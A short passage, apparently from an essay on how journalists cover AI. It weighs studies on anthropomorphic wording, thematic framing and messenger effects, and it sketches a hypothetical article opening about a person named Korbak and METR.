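Critics often advise reporters to stop describing AI in human terms, such as "thinks" or "wants". The New York University experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues suggests that this would change readers' opinions very little. Neutral wording may still be more accurate, but reporters would make better use of their time by finding out who approved a release.

The FrameWorks Institute's preference for the wide-angle lens has somewhat more support, since Gross's thematic version was more persuasive and coverage of election tactics left people knowing less. Reporters can still write about people while taking both results into account. An article on Korbak, for example, could open with the guard taking his badge and then explain the rules for talking to METR.

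Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger hardly mattered. If this also holds for famous messengers, reporters could quote the person who knows most about a subject without losing much influence on readers. But fewer people might read the story, because a story about Korbak has to compete for clicks with one about Musk.
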